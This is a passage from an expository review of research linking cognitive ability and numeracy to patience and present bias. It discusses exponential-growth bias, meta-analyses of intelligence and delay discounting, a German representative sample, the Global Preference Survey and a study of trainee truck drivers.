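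In *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, Goda, Levy and colleagues (2015) estimated present bias (beta) and the long-run discount factor (delta) for each person in a broad sample of Americans. They separately tested how well each person understood compound growth. Present bias and exponential-growth bias, the tendency to misjudge compound growth, were both common, and Goda and colleagues describe them as distinct traits. Each predicted retirement savings, as did the long-run discount factor.

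Levy and Tasoff derive conditions under which people with exponential-growth bias, the tendency to underestimate compound growth, behave inconsistently over time. A saver who expects $300 and finds $673 in the account will probably revise her spending plans, though her preferences have not changed. An observer who saw only the revised plan could mistake the change for present bias.

An ordinary choice list already states the later sum, so the bias need not make anyone look impatient. It matters only if people try to work out the return. Someone who ignores compounding would calculate the return on Frederick's one-month choice as 12 × 11.8%, or about 141% a year, when the true figure is 280%. For $9 now against $100 in ten years, the same person would get about 101% a year instead of 27%. The bias makes short waits look less profitable than they are and long waits more profitable, which would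 help to explain why Frederick's low and high scorers differed more over one month than over ten years. It cannot be the whole explanation, since 141% is still far more than most loans cost. Many of those who took the $3,400 probably did not work out a return, or had some other reason to want the money.

### Displaying the interest rate

If people turn down good returns because they fail to notice them, stating the interest rate should make them more patient. *DRIFT* (Read, Frederick and Scholten, 2012) cites a 1999 study by Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams that found this effect for small sums and short delays, but the experiments in *DRIFT* show that it does not hold in general. In one, 630 people made hypothetical choices between taking a sum now, either $700 or $70,000, and waiting for more. Some saw the extra money stated as a dollar amount and others as an annual rate. The table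 shows how often people chose to wait when the question described waiting as an investment.

| Description of the extra money | $700, one year | $700, ten years | $70,000, one year | $70,000, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in dollars | 23% | 30% | 66% | 62% |
| Annual interest rate | 50% | 39% | 65% | 48% |

Stating the rate doubled patience for $700 over one year, made no difference for $70,000 over one year and reduced patience for $70,000 over ten years. If stating the rate had only helped people see the return, it should not have made them less patient about the larger sum. Read and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention. They propose that people weigh the extra dollars, the percentage gain and the annual rate against the length of the wait, and give more weight to whichever of these the question shows. An extra $56 on $700 looks small, 8% looks respectable and an extra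 $5,600 on $70,000 looks large, though all three are the same return over one year.

Exponential growth bias may contribute to the fall over ten years. At 8% a year, $70,000 earns about $81,000 in that time, but someone who ignores compounding expects $56,000. Not every effect of presentation comes from arithmetic, however. Describing a one-year wait for extra money on $70,000 as an investment raised the share of people willing to wait from 47% to 66%, even though the sums were the same.

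The display also changed how patience varied with delay. For $700, people were more willing to wait ten years than one year when they saw the sum, but less willing when they saw the rate. Economists often infer from greater patience over longer delays that discount rates fall with time, and treat this as indirect evidence of time inconsistency. That inference is risky if the pattern reverses when the same return appears in another form.

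Read and colleagues' averages don't show whether displaying the rate narrows the gap between more and less numerate people. *Individual differences in competent consumer choice* (Graffeo, Polonio and Bonini, 2015) reviews research in which less numerate people's decisions, such as how much to donate, depended more on how numbers were presented. If the same holds for choices about time, displaying the rate should narrow the gap for small sums and short waits. Over ten years it could widen the gap, because less numerate people would underestimate the growth most. Researchers could test this directly by measuring people's numeracy first and then displaying the rate to a random half of them.

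Patience also depends on which numbers people compare. In *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, Reeck and colleagues (2017) distinguish people who compare two options feature by feature, such as one sum with the other, from people who evaluate each option as a whole. Those who compared features chose more patiently, and when the researchers unobtrusively changed how people searched, their choices changed too. But people who compared features were also more easily swayed by how the options were presented. Numerate people are usually less easily swayed, so the habit of comparing sums is probably distinct from skill at arithmetic.

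### Rewards that need no calculation

If skill with arithmetic explains the link, test scores should be unrelated to patience when there is no return to calculate. Frederick's results for choices about massages and having a tooth pulled fit this prediction. The results for overnight delivery fit less well. Deciding what it is worth to have a book tomorrow doesn't require knowing how interest works, but students with higher scores on the CRT and on judging arguments offered less, as Frederick's high scorers had. They might dislike waiting less, or they might be more careful about paying for small conveniences.

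Rating one's own impulsiveness involves no calculation either, and this rating was the only item that all three of Thomson and Oppenheimer's tests predicted. Skill at arithmetic alone can't easily explain that result, but a self-rating is weaker evidence than a choice. The students who were better at judging arguments also said they thought less about their future (a correlation of −0.25), which would be unexpected if they were simply more patient.

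## Intelligence and delay discounting across psychological studies

Frederick found a correlation of 0.12 between patience and scores on the CRT, which has only three problems. Longer intelligence tests measure ability more reliably, and psychologists have compared scores on them with delay discounting since the early 1960s. In most of these studies, participants choose between a reward now and a larger one later, so the studies measure patience, possibly mixed with present bias, and do not test time consistency.

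### The 2008 meta-analysis

Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined earlier results in a meta-analysis. They searched two electronic databases and found 24 eligible studies, which supplied 26 correlations. The weighted mean correlation was −0.23, so more intelligent people tended to discount delayed rewards less.

The random-effects model treats the true correlation as varying between studies and estimates its average. The relation in a particular setting could therefore be much weaker or stronger than this average. If the true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.10, for example, about 95% of them would lie between −0.43 and −0.03.

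Shamosh and Gray also tested whether features of the studies changed the result. Neither the type of intelligence test nor the measure of discounting made a difference. The relation was similar for choices between dated rewards and for tasks in which people wait for the larger reward. But it was weaker in studies that paid by chance, either by giving participants some probability of receiving a reward or by picking one of their choices at random to pay out. Studies with only hypothetical rewards and studies that paid out every choice both found stronger relations, so hypothetical money alone probably does not create the link. A lottery adds risk to the decision, which may make differences in patience harder to detect. Economists often pay this way, so their studies may find weaker relations.

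Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, report that the meta-analysis also found a stronger relation in more recent publications and in samples that were older, better educated, richer and more intelligent. They treat these patterns with caution because there were few studies, most of the comparisons were exploratory, and some of the characteristics overlap. For instance, older samples also tend to have more education when many of the other participants are children.

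Shamosh and Gray found no evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to leave null results unpublished. Researchers usually check for this bias by testing whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies were published only when they found large effects. With 26 correlations, this test can miss a moderate bias.

If the true correlation between intelligence and delay discounting is −0.23, a study of 50 people can easily produce anything between −0.48 and 0.05. Averaging many such studies removes most of this chance error, but not a flaw that the studies share. If wealthier people score higher on intelligence tests and can also better afford to wait, the average of 24 studies that ignore wealth will include the influence of wealth.

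Averaging does not correct for unreliable measurement either. Random error in the two measures shrinks a correlation by a predictable amount:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of discounting × reliability of the test)

Keidel and colleagues report that people's discounting scores on two occasions correlate between 0.5 and 0.8. If the reliability is 0.65 for discounting and 0.9 for the intelligence test, the published average correlation of −0.23 implies a true correlation of about −0.30. The relation between the underlying traits may therefore be somewhat stronger than the published average, though still far from strong.

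Another weakness of the meta-analysis is its mix of participants. *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality* (Yeh, Myerson and Green, 2020) points out that more than half of the studies tested children. Only three of the others avoided special groups such as drug users and psychiatric patients, and only one of those three found a significant correlation. The average of −0.23 was therefore weak evidence about healthy adults when it was published.

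### Studies that found no relation

In 2001, Monterosso and colleagues found no relation between IQ and discount rates among cocaine users. In 2005, Kirby, Winston and Santiesteban found no reliable relation between college students' discount rates and their SAT scores, but students who discounted more steeply had lower college grades. One possible reason is that patience affects how much students work, which probably matters more for grades earned over a term than for a single test.

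A weak relation is hard to detect in both groups. Drug users tend to discount steeply, so they may differ less from one another than people in general do, and colleges select students partly by SAT score, which narrows the range of scores. If scores within a college vary half as much as in the population, a correlation of −0.23 shrinks to about −0.12. A researcher would then need around 570 students for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 150 people from the whole population. Still, the relation may be absent in some groups, so the null results are a reason not to apply the average correlation to every group.

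Hosseini (2015), in *Temporal Discounting and Cognitive Abilities in a Developmental Sample*, also found no relation between cognitive ability and any of three standard measures of discounting among children and adolescents aged 8 to 14. However, participants who always took the immediate reward differed in cognitive ability from those who switched to the later reward at some point. Hosseini suggests that many children of this age may not recognise that the two rewards compete. A child may always take the immediate reward out of impatience or without considering the later one, and a standard discounting score cannot distinguish these cases.

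### Working memory and the prefrontal cortex

To choose a distant reward, a person may have to keep it in mind while ignoring one that is available now. This uses working memory, which could explain why more intelligent people wait. Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues (2008), in *Individual differences in delay discounting*, tested this idea with 103 healthy adults, who made hypothetical choices between money now and more money later and took tests of intelligence and working memory. One of the memory tests was the 3-back task, in which people see a series of items and judge whether each one matches the one three places earlier.

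People with higher general intelligence (g) and better working memory both discounted delayed rewards less. But once the researchers accounted for g, working memory scores did not improve their prediction of discounting. They concluded that whatever links working memory to patience is also part of g. Working memory may still matter, since a process that contributes to both intelligence and patience would produce the same pattern. An experiment that trains working memory and then measures patience would test this more directly.

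On another day, the participants did memory tasks in a brain scanner. Activity in the left anterior prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, correlated at 0.26 with g and at −0.40 with discounting. This activity also accounted statistically for part of the relation between the two. Suppose the correlation between g and discounting was −0.23. The activity would then predict discounting with a standardised coefficient of about −0.37 after allowing for g, and the part of the relation that runs through it would be

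0.26 × (−0.37) ≈ −0.10

More than half of the relation would remain unexplained.

According to *Why Delaying Gratification is Smart*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release about the study, the researchers suggest that the region helps people manage complex problems, which raises their intelligence scores, and handle several goals at once, which helps them wait. The scanner recorded activity during memory tasks, not during choices about money, so the finding is consistent with this explanation but does not show that the region was involved when people decided to wait.

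A sample of 103 leaves the size of these correlations uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.43 for the correlation of 0.26, and from about −0.55 to −0.22 for the correlation of −0.40. The true correlations may be weaker than the published ones. According to the press release, no other brain region showed the same relation, and when researchers test several regions, chance tends to inflate the correlation in the one that reaches significance. The brain data were collected at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether the activity causes patience or whether a third factor, such as education, affects both.

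### Studies that measured several abilities

Basile and Toplak (2015), in *Four converging measures of temporal discounting*, gave 99 university students a test of vocabulary and visual reasoning. They also tested executive functions, the skills used to control attention and actions, such as holding back an automatic response or switching between tasks. The students made 100 hypothetical choices between a sum now and either $100 or $10,000 one month to 25 years later. Intelligence correlated with patience at 0.27 to 0.30, depending on how the choices were scored. Executive functions correlated with patience at 0.22 on the main measure, but did not predict it significantly once Basile and Toplak controlled for intelligence.

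Intelligence no longer significantly predicted patient choices when Basile and Toplak controlled for scores on a questionnaire about how much people consider the distant consequences of their actions. More intelligent students scored higher on the questionnaire (a correlation of 0.42), whereas Frederick's high scorers on the CRT said they thought less about their future. Intelligent people may wait because they think further ahead, but the questionnaire is close to a self-report of patience, so it should predict patient choices anyway.

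One score helps test the arithmetic explanation because it counted waiting only when the later sum offered a simple return of at least 40% a year. Choosing $100 in a year over $60 now counted, but choosing it over $90 now did not. If ability mainly helped people recognise a good return, it should correlate more strongly with this score than with general willingness to wait. Intelligence correlated at 0.27 with both, but the comparison is not very informative because the two scores correlated with each other at 0.93.

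Yeh and colleagues analysed data on a much larger sample of 1,206 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 from the Human Connectome Project, which maps connections in the brain. Participants took 11 cognitive tests and made hypothetical choices between a smaller sum immediately and either $200 or $40,000 after a delay of one month to ten years. The immediate sum changed after each choice to estimate how much money now was worth as much to them as the later amount. For example, someone who chose $100 today over $200 in a month would next choose between $50 today and the same $200.

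Patience correlated with g at 0.21 for the smaller sum and 0.25 for the larger, close to the 2008 average. The table gives the correlations for seven of the individual tests, before and after Yeh and colleagues adjusted for income and education.

| Test | $200, before | $200, after | $40,000, before | $40,000, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Reading words aloud | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
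| Completing visual patterns | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Matching the angle of two lines | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Working memory | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Ignoring distracting arrows | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Comparing pictures at speed | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The correlations in the first four rows stayed significant after the adjustment, but those for working memory did not. Vocabulary was the best predictor of patience, though it requires no arithmetic, while a test of ignoring distractions barely predicted it. These results fit poorly with the view that patience mainly depends on suppressing impulses. The vocabulary result also differs from the null result in Shenhav and colleagues' smaller sample.

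Yeh and colleagues conclude that specific abilities matter more than general ability (g). Others could object that the four tests that kept their relation to patience are also the four that reflect g most strongly. The correlations partly support Yeh and colleagues' conclusion. If g fully explained the link between the tests and patience, each test's correlation with patience should be roughly its correlation with g multiplied by 0.25. For a test that asks people to sort pictures by changing rules, the predicted correlation is 0.55 × 0.25, or about 0.14, but the actual correlation for the $40,000 choices was 0.06. For vocabulary, the predicted correlation is 0.18 and the actual one was 0.27. Verbal skill, or something associated with it, such as schooling, seems to add to the effect of g.

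Adjusting for income and education reduced the significant correlations by a third, from an average of 0.18 to 0.12, so background may explain part of the relation. The adjustment could also hide some of the real connection, because ability and patience can both help a person stay in school and earn more, which would make income and education partly results of the traits under study. Yeh and colleagues think influence probably runs in both directions.

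Age may also matter. *Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons* reports that older people with lower cognitive function discounted more steeply, even after adjustment for education, income and chronic illness. The relation held when the researchers excluded people who scored low on a dementia screening test. In old age, though, a low cognitive score can reflect decline as well as lifelong ability.

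Keidel and colleagues cite two more large studies, which found correlations with magnitudes of 0.17 to 0.28 and 0.27 to 0.31. In 2021 they still used the 2008 figure of −0.23 as the pooled estimate and called for new large-scale or meta-analytic work. The later results suggest this figure was about right for patience in hypothetical choices about money, despite the weak selection of studies behind it.

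### Steep discounting and reversed plans

Psychologists often summarise a person's discounting with a single number, k, which comes from the hyperbolic model:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the present value of a sum A received after a delay D, and a larger k means steeper discounting. The discount rate falls as the delay grows, whereas in the exponential model it is constant. Basile and Toplak found that the hyperbolic curve fitted their students' choices somewhat better than the exponential one. For the $100 reward, the hyperbolic curve explained 79.5% of the variation and the exponential curve 73.5%.

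Even when this curve fits well, a correlation between ability and k is not necessarily evidence about time consistency, because a lower k does not always mean fewer reversals. This can be true of a choice between $100 and $120 a week later, even if people's preferences stay the same over time.

| k per day | If the $100 is due today | If the $100 is due in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 against 112: waits | 78 against 89: plans to wait |
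| 0.05 | 100 against 89: takes $100 | 42 against 44: plans to wait |
| 0.5 | 100 against 27: takes $100 | 6.7 against 6.5: plans to take $100 |

Only the person with a k of 0.05 will reverse a plan, so someone whose k fell from 0.5 to 0.05 would become more patient but, on this pair of payments, less consistent.

### Genetic correlations

The largest study of discounting and ability, *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues, 2025), analysed DNA from 134,935 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe who had volunteered for research. Participants made 27 choices between money now and more money later, and the researchers excluded those whose answers were too inconsistent. They then tested millions of common genetic variants for an association with the discount rate, k. Together, the variants explained about 10% of the differences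 in discounting, and the researchers identified 11 regions of the genome associated with it.

A genetic correlation measures how far the genetic variants associated with one trait are also associated with another. Discounting had a genetic correlation of −0.39 with intelligence, −0.57 with educational attainment and −0.16 with executive function, so variants associated with higher intelligence tend to be associated with greater patience. The same research group's first study, in 2018, had 23,217 participants and found a stronger genetic correlation with childhood IQ, of −0.63 (standard error 0.17). The two results are compatible given that standard error, but the later study includes participants from the first, so they are not independent. The later study also did not confirm the first study's link between a variant and discounting.

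A genetic correlation of −0.39 sounds much stronger than the usual −0.23, but the two numbers measure different things. The amount that these variants contribute to the ordinary correlation also depends on how much of each trait they explain. If they explain 10% of the differences in discounting and, say, 20% of those in intelligence, their contribution is

−0.39 × √(0.10 × 0.20) ≈ −0.06

The shared variants would account for about a quarter of a correlation of −0.23.

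The genetic overlap also does not show that intelligence makes people patient. The same variants could affect both traits through separate biological routes. They could also help people stay in school, and the income that follows could make waiting easier. Thorpe and colleagues suggest that patience could come first, since education demands work towards distant rewards. If educated people tend to marry each other, their children will inherit variants for different traits together, which can create a genetic correlation without shared biology. And 23andMe's volunteers are older, richer and better educated than the general population.

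Results from children narrow these possibilities a little. *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* links genetic scores for both traits, calculated from studies of adults, to discounting in preadolescents. Children of that age have not finished school or earned a salary, so their own careers cannot explain the link. But they share genes with the parents who raise them, so a genetic score for education may partly reflect the home a child grows up in.

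Thorpe and colleagues also estimated the genetic influences on discounting after removing those it shares with education, intelligence and executive function. Of 70 genetic correlations between discounting and other traits, 19 persisted, including those with smoking and with a tendency not to plan. Discounting therefore has genetic influences that these measures of ability and education do not capture.

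## A representative sample of German adults and a survey of 76 countries

Most samples in research on ability and patience consist of students and volunteers, who usually choose between hypothetical sums of money. For *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, Dohmen, Falk and two colleagues (2010) instead tested a random sample of German adults and offered them real money. The same four economists and two others later measured patience in 76 countries, but they used hypothetical sums and did not test ability. Neither project tested whether people's choices were consistent over time.

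### The interviews in Germany

According to the German study's 2009 working paper, interviewers visited 1,012 people aged 17 or older at home in June and July 2005. They started from random addresses in 179 voting districts and called at every third household. A computer then randomly assigned each person an invitation to make choices about either time or lotteries. Of the 532 people invited to make choices about time, 500 took part.

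Before these choices, the interviewers gave two ability tests of 90 seconds each. In one, a screen showed nine unfamiliar symbols, each paired with a digit from 1 to 9. Symbols then appeared one at a time, and people typed the matching digits as fast as they could. In the other, people named as many animals as possible. Both tests resemble parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which is widely used. Dohmen and colleagues averaged the two scores. The tests mainly measure mental speed, although naming animals also draws on education and experience. The choice list involves arithmetic but neither test does, so a shared need for arithmetic cannot explain a link between test scores and patience.

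About one person in ten refused each test, and more scores were lost to recording problems. This left 415 people with scores on both tests and a set of time choices. If people who expected to do badly were more likely to refuse, these 415 are somewhat less representative than the original sample.

The choice list had 20 rows. Each offered €100 today or a larger sum in 12 months, rising from €102.50 in the first row to €156.20 in the last. The later sum was

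100 × (1 + r/2)²

where r is the annual return, with interest added twice a year. The return rose by 2.5 percentage points per row, from 2.5% to 50%. In row 12, for example, r was 30% and the later sum was about €132.

The interviewer went through the rows in order. When a person first chose to wait, the interviewer asked whether he or she would also wait for every larger sum. Everyone agreed, and the interviewer filled in the remaining rows. This procedure leaves little room for contradictory answers, so the study cannot show whether ability predicts choice consistency.

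Each participant had a one-in-seven chance of receiving a payment, and the computer picked the row that determined it. Winners received a cheque by post shortly after the interview, whichever option they had chosen, but a cheque for the later sum could be cashed only after 12 months. Since the same survey company posted both kinds of cheque, doubts about whether it would pay should have had little effect on the choice.

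### The size of the relation

People with higher ability scores were less impatient. The rank correlation, which compares how people rank on the two measures, was −0.124, about as strong as the relation Frederick found with the CRT and about half as strong as the average of −0.23 in the 2008 meta-analysis. With 415 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to −0.03, so the true relation among German adults could be almost as strong as the meta-analysis average or close to zero.

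Participants whose ability scores were one standard deviation higher switched to the later payment about 1.5 rows earlier, which means they required a return almost 4 percentage points lower. Dohmen and colleagues put this reduction at 14.6% for the median participant. Someone who would otherwise need €131 to wait a year would need about €126. Required returns were high overall. The median participant required between 27.5% and 30% a year, and a sizeable group took the €100 even when the alternative was €156.20.

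Short tests may partly explain why the correlation is weaker than in the psychological studies. The two ability scores correlated at only 0.41. If both measure the same ability, their average has a reliability of about 0.58. Assuming a reliability of 0.65 for the time choices, the correlation between the underlying traits would be

−0.124 / √(0.58 × 0.65) ≈ −0.20

The payment method may matter too, because the meta-analysis found weaker relations in studies that paid by chance.

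The result for mental speed is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In the American sample that Yeh and colleagues analysed, speed at comparing pictures barely predicted patience. In Germany, a score one standard deviation higher on the symbol test alone went with switching 1.3 rows earlier. Age could explain the difference, since the Americans were all between 22 and 37 and mental speed declines steadily after the twenties. The German relation was stronger among people over 45 (2.3 rows) than among younger people (1.1 rows), but this gap could easily be due to chance.

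Neither this study nor Frederick's gives good evidence that the relation differs between men and women. Here it was 1.7 rows among men and 1.2 among women, and only the result for men was statistically significant. Frederick found wider gaps among women.

### Education, income and personality

Dohmen and colleagues repeated the analysis, holding more characteristics constant each time. Each row of the table adds to the characteristics in the rows above it.

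| Characteristics held constant | Rows earlier per standard deviation of ability | Standard error | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 0.48 | 415 |
| Sex, age and height | 1.35 | 0.52 | 413 |
| Education and number of children | 1.26 | 0.55 | 413 |
| Income and shortage of cash | 1.13 | 0.57 | 391 |
| Personality | 0.97 | 0.57 | 384 |

The study measured cash shortage by asking participants whether they could pay an unexpected bill of €1,000 within two weeks. The personality questionnaire covered conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness, openness and neuroticism, none of which significantly predicted impatience.

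With every control included, the relation is 37% smaller than at first and significant only at the 10% level. Its 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 2.1 rows. Dohmen and colleagues describe the relation as robust. The estimate does shrink only gradually as controls are added, but the sample of fewer than 400 people is too small to show whether most of the relation or almost none of it is independent of background.

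Controlling for people's highest qualification and number of children reduced the estimate for ability by less than a tenth of a row. Income was a clearer predictor of patience. People in households with twice the income switched about 1.7 rows earlier, slightly more than the shift for one standard deviation of ability. People who could not have paid the €1,000 bill switched about 1.8 rows later, but this estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. One yes-or-no question is also a crude measure of how badly someone needs money today.

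Impatience could lower a person's test score if impatient people rush and make mistakes. Dohmen and colleagues consider this unlikely because both tests lasted 90 seconds however fast people worked. They also found that impatient people did not make mistakes at a higher rate.

Another possibility is that ability is related to how people value additional money rather than how they value the future. In the other half of the sample, people with lower scores were more reluctant to take a gamble, which economists often explain by assuming that each extra euro is worth less than the one before. Valuing money this way also makes people look impatient. For example, suppose two people both give a benefit in a year 90% of its immediate value, and would spend the money when they receive it. The one who values money in proportion to its amount needs €111 in a year to give up €100 today, while the one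 who values it in proportion to the square root of the amount needs €123.

The 2007 version of the study reports that the relation between ability and impatience stayed much the same after allowing for this effect. However, no participant made both sets of choices, so the researchers could not use a person's own lottery choices to correct that person's discount rate.

### The arbitrage objection

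An impatient person can have a good reason to choose the later payment, because the interest on a loan may be lower than the return the list offers for waiting. Someone who can borrow at 10% a year should wait in every row that returns more than 10%, however much she wants to spend €100 today. If she has savings, she can spend €100 of them now instead of borrowing, and replace the money with the cheque.

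Economists call this arbitrage. If clever people are more likely to think of it, they could be just as impatient as everyone else and still look more patient on the list.

To test this, the interviewers asked people after the experiment whether they had thought about market interest rates while choosing. About 37% said yes, and people with higher scores on either ability test were more likely to say so. Those who had thought about interest rates switched about 5.4 rows earlier than others with similar ability, education, income and access to cash, which means they required a return nearly 14 percentage points lower.

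When Dohmen and colleagues held this answer about interest rates constant along with the background controls, the relation with ability fell by roughly 15%, from 1.13 rows to 0.96, and was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.07). In the 2007 version, the relation also held when the researchers left out everyone who had thought about interest rates.

The median required return of 27.5% is also evidence against widespread arbitrage, because someone who could borrow at 10% and reasoned this way would never demand that much to wait. Most participants either could not borrow on such terms or did not connect the list with their other finances. Arbitrage would also have been a lot of trouble for a payment of about €100 that six out of seven people would not receive, although the calculation could still have influenced their answers.

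The interviewers' question is only a rough test for arbitrage, however, because people can think about interest rates without planning to borrow. Some may just have noticed that the list paid far more than a savings account, and this skill with numbers could also explain Frederick's results. Others may have waited for different reasons and mentioned interest rates afterwards because it sounded sensible. The check makes arbitrage unlikely to explain the whole relation, but it cannot separate a low discount rate from skill at recognising a good return. Random mistakes can also bias the row at which people switch, and Dohmen and colleagues had no second measure of impatience to check for this.

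### Why the list cannot detect present bias

The German study used only one delay, starting today, so the answers depend on the product of beta and delta. Suppose two people value money in proportion to its amount, one with a beta of 0.8 and a delta of 1 for the whole year, the other with a beta of 1 and a delta of 0.8. Both need more than €125 to wait, so both switch in row 10, where the later payment is €126.50, although only the first has present bias. The difference of 1.5 rows between people of higher and lower ability could come from either parameter.

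A second list with payments in 12 and 24 months could have distinguished the two people. The first would wait in every row, while the second would still switch in row 10. Even then, the study would only have inferred present bias, because Dohmen and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose again when a payment fell due.

Present bias may have had little influence on the answers. The "today" option was a cheque that arrived by post, so nobody could spend the money on the day of the interview.

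### The Global Preference Survey

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, examined the same question in about 80,000 people from 76 countries, which contain about 90% of the world's population. The polling company Gallup included their survey questions in its 2012 World Poll, with representative samples of about 1,000 people in most countries.

The survey measured patience in two ways. First, people made five hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months, with each offer depending on the previous answer. In the German version, the first choice was between €100 today and €154 in a year. Someone who took the €100 was next offered €185. If she agreed to wait for that, the offer fell to €169, and if she then preferred the €100, it rose to €177. The five answers place each person on a 32-step scale from very impatient to very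 patient. The method is quick, but a careless first answer can distort the result, because someone who takes the €100 by mistake never sees a later offer below €158.

Second, people rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to give up something beneficial today to benefit more in the future. This rating made up 29% of the final patience score, and the five choices made up the other 71%. Falk and colleagues had selected both questions and their weights because this combination best predicted how 409 German undergraduates chose between real payments.

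Gallup also tested the questions in 22 countries. Some people, especially where inflation had recently been high, said their answer would depend on inflation or that they would always take the money now. The researchers therefore told everyone to assume prices would stay the same. They also scaled the sums to each country's median household income. If people follow the instruction, these steps remove some reasons for taking money early that are unrelated to patience.

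The survey used a self-rating instead of an ability test. People rated from 0 to 10 how well the statement "I am good at math" described them. With sex, age and country held constant, each extra point was associated with 0.028 standard deviations more patience. A person who gave a 10 was therefore about 0.28 standard deviations more patient, on average, than one who gave a 0. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3 points, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.07 or 0.08, which is weaker than in the German study.

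Falk and colleagues write that the relation has the same direction and is significant in almost all countries. In the study's online appendix, the estimate is positive in 74 of the 76 countries and very close to zero in the two exceptions, Morocco and Turkey, but it is significant at the 10% level in only 57. In the United States and Canada, where much of the earlier research took place, it is positive but not significant.

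The relation may still exist in the countries with null results. The pattern of significant estimates suggests that the standard error in a typical country is about 0.012. If the true figure were 0.028 everywhere, about three-quarters of the countries would produce a significant result, and exactly three-quarters (57 of 76) did. The strength of the relation probably varies somewhat, since the estimates for Mexico (0.087) and Haiti (0.102) are too far above the average to be easily explained by chance. In Germany, where the earlier study had found a relation with tested ability, the estimate was 0.045.

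Falk and colleagues conclude that the relation is fairly universal and arguably not a product of particular institutions, schools or values. The similar results across countries support this only if people's ratings of their own maths skill are a good substitute for measured cognitive ability. The researchers cite studies in which maths skill correlates with general cognitive ability and self-ratings correlate with test results. But a self-rating also reflects confidence and whom people compare themselves with. For this reason, the researchers do not compare ratings across countries, but an engineer and a farmer in the same country may also have different standards. Such differences add noise, which would make the relation look weaker than it is.

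Answering habits could have the opposite effect. Some people tend to give high numbers on any scale from 0 to 10, which would create a correlation between their maths rating and their rated willingness to wait. There is some reason to suspect this, because the maths rating predicted all six traits in the survey, including altruism and willingness to take revenge. The relation was strongest for trust (0.056 per point), which the survey measured with a single self-rating, and weakest for patience, which depended least on self-ratings.

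If rated willingness to wait rose as steeply with the maths rating as trust did, that one question would contribute about 0.29 × 0.056, or 0.016, to the result for patience. Rescaling the combined score to a standard deviation of 1 would raise this to about 0.02, more than half of the 0.028 that Falk and colleagues found. Analysing the five money choices alone would avoid this problem.

Schooling could also explain part of the relation. When Falk and colleagues held income, religion, health and opinions of local institutions constant, and compared people within the same region, the estimate fell only from 0.028 to 0.023. But they did not control for education. People who have spent longer at school have more reason to call themselves good at maths, and more patient people in the survey were also better educated.

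## Present bias and plan reversals, beginning with 1,066 trainee truck drivers

The choice list in the German interviews had only one pair of dates, so it could not separate present bias (beta) from steady discounting (delta). Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, used four lists with different pairs of dates, which allows separate estimates of the two. They compared trainee truck drivers' choices with their scores on three ability tests, then used the employer's records to see who stayed in the job. The job records come closer than the choice lists to showing whether people carry out a plan.

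### The drivers and their tests

The researchers ran the experiment on 23 Saturdays between December 2005 and August 2006, at a large trucking company's training school in the American Midwest. About 91% of invited trainees took part. In their 2011 study of the same drivers, Burks and colleagues report that the average driver was 37 years old and that 70% had family incomes below $30,000. The average credit score was 588, below the usual subprime cutoff of 620. The drivers are a useful check on results from students, but many were probably short of cash, which can look like impatience.

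The drivers took a nonverbal test of visual patterns and a numeracy test, and played a game called Hit 15. A driver and a computer took turns adding one, two or three points to a shared total, and whoever reached 15 won. A player who brings the total to 11 can always win on the next turn, because the opponent can reach only 12, 13 or 14. Similarly, a player can secure 11 by first reaching 7, and 7 by first reaching 3. Finding this strategy requires working backwards from the goal, so the researchers treat the game as a test of planning. Scores on all three tests shared a common factor, as expected if each partly measures general intelligence.

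### Higher scorers had higher betas and deltas

Scores on the pattern test correlated at 0.139 with beta and 0.126 with delta. The common factor of the three tests correlated at 0.203 with beta and 0.195 with delta. More able drivers appeared both less present-biased (higher beta) and more patient (higher delta), and these relations remained after adjustment for age, race, sex, schooling, income and personality.

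Beta and delta correlated with each other at 0.468, so a link between ability and one of them could produce an apparent link with the other. The published correlations allow a check. With delta held constant, the correlation between the pattern test and beta is

(0.139 − 0.126 × 0.468) / √((1 − 0.126²)(1 − 0.468²)) ≈ 0.09

The corresponding figure for delta, with beta held constant, is 0.07. Both are small, but in a sample of about 1,000 neither is likely to be due to chance.

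The differences look larger when expressed as rates of return. Burks and colleagues estimate that the bottom quarter on the pattern test required about 6% more per day than the top quarter to wait in the short term, and about 6% more per month to wait in the long term.

### The argument against impulse control

Burks and colleagues found that cognitive ability had similar relations with beta and delta. They concluded that better impulse control does not fit as the main explanation for the link between ability and patience. An impulse to take the money should matter only when some of it is available today, so if impulse control were the main reason, ability should predict beta more strongly than delta.

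Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2008) report a more direct test in their earlier working paper, *Cognitive Skills Explain Economic Preferences, Strategic Behavior, and Job Attachment among Truckers*. They calculated the sooner sum that each driver valued as much as $80 later, and analysed the two lists with a payment today separately from the two without. Scores on the pattern test predicted this sum about equally well in both cases. The coefficients were 0.176 (standard error 0.040) with a payment today and 0.184 (0.045) without, so drivers who scored one standard deviation higher valued the later $80 about 2% more in each case. If ability predicted patience only because it helped drivers resist immediate money, the coefficient without a payment today should have been close to zero.

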